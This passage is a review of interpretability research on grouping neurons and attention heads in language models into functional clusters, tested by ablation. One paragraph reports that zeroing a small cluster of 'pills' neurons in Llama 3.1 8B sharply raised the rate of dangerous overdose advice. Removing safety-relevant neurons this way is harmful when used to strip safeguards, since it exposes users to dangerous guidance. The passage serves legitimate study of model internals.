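| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the lead of the top token over the runner-up | 8.74% |
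| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The groups based on activation alone did no better than the shuffled ones, which is a serious problem for clustering by activity. Neurons that are strongly active on the same prompts apparently don't form groups that the predictions depend on, at least when each prompt contributes only its five most active neurons per layer. Including the gradient more than tripled the coverage. The comparison somewhat favours scores that use the gradient, because the team measures success by the same prediction the gradient is computed from, but the tests use only removals.

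*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) describes a group of attention heads that looked convincing based on activity but failed a removal test. Xu clustered the heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, separately for prompts that the model routes to different experts. The clusters matched known types of head better than those from random divisions of the prompts, by about three standard deviations. But when Xu switched off the best cluster, the model's predictions improved.

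Clusters in two ordinary models did pass the same test, which compares the damage from removing a cluster with the damage from removing five random groups of the same number of heads. In OLMo 1B, removing a cluster of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, while removing random groups from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average. But the intact model got only 1% of these prompts right, so the result is little evidence about an ability the model actually has. Five random groups are also too few for a reliable comparison. In another of Xu's tests, the damage was 36 standard deviations above the average for the random groups, mainly because the damage from those five groups happened to vary very little.

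### Groups that work together and groups that are alike

Shilov and colleagues link neurons whether or not the neurons are similar. In the hospital comparison, this is like grouping people who are often needed for the same operations. Such a group could contain a surgeon and a nurse, or just several surgeons who can stand in for one another. The "an" neurons seem to be like the interchangeable surgeons, since they promote the same words. The researchers expect other groups to consist of neurons that carry out successive steps, but they have not yet shown which groups these are.

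Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, instead group neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that are alike. For each prompt they calculate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. Two neurons therefore get an upstream similarity, *a*, and a downstream similarity, *b*, which the researchers combine as

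$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

with negative similarities set to zero. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, then *s* is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons need to be alike on both sides to score well. With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% when the researchers applied *k*-means to the same information.

This method separates steps of a computation that grouping by joint influence might combine. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. After the researchers zeroed a cluster that promotes capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Zeroing a cluster that responds to Dallas and Texas reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing most of the other clusters had little effect, perhaps because some are redundant.

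The same researchers applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers to the unaltered prompt. Zeroing a cluster of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, although the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase in harmful advice, because zeroing another cluster, of 51 neurons, reduced harmful answers to zero. The 13 neurons seem to help the model avoid dangerous advice on this prompt. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, the researchers chose the behaviour first and clustered only the neurons that influence it.

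### What the groups do, and what the search can miss

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify the groups by function. From one resolution setting, they took the 5,281 groups that explain at least ten held-out prompts. The model assigned each group to one of eight classes based on examples of its effects.

| What the groups do | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
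| Complete common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppress particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Handle formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Apply grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Complete parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Promote the vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieve information or calculate | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of the groups have narrow effects on particular words. One promotes "each" only when "other" is about to follow. Another suppresses "fraction". Grammar groups are rare but apply to many prompts, as expected of a rule such as the choice between "is" and "are".

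Only 3.7% of the groups retrieve information or calculate, which fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts usually depend on many neurons. One of these groups has 42 neurons in four layers and takes part in multiplication, division and unit conversion. Without it, the model completes "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47. The researchers warn that the automatic labels may be wrong or too broad, so the percentages are rough.

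The method itself may also favour simple functions, because it scores and removes neurons only at the last token of a prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and others may combine them at the equals sign. The method can find only the neurons that act at the equals sign. It is likely to miss earlier processing in the same way for any behaviour that depends on a long stretch of text.

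Frequent behaviours are also easier to find, because two neurons must appear together at least five times in the discovery data before they can be linked. Shilov and colleagues found that the groups depend on which texts they use. The groups also depend on γ. The best single value covered 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.28% for all six values together. Adding eight more values raised the total only to 10.37%, so finer or coarser settings are unlikely to reveal much more in the same graph.

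Each neuron belongs to only one group at each setting, so if a neuron should belong to two groups, one of them will lack it and may fail the tests. Pooling the six settings helps a little, because a neuron can belong to different groups at different settings. But a prompt that no group explains may still depend on a small set of neurons that the search failed to group together.
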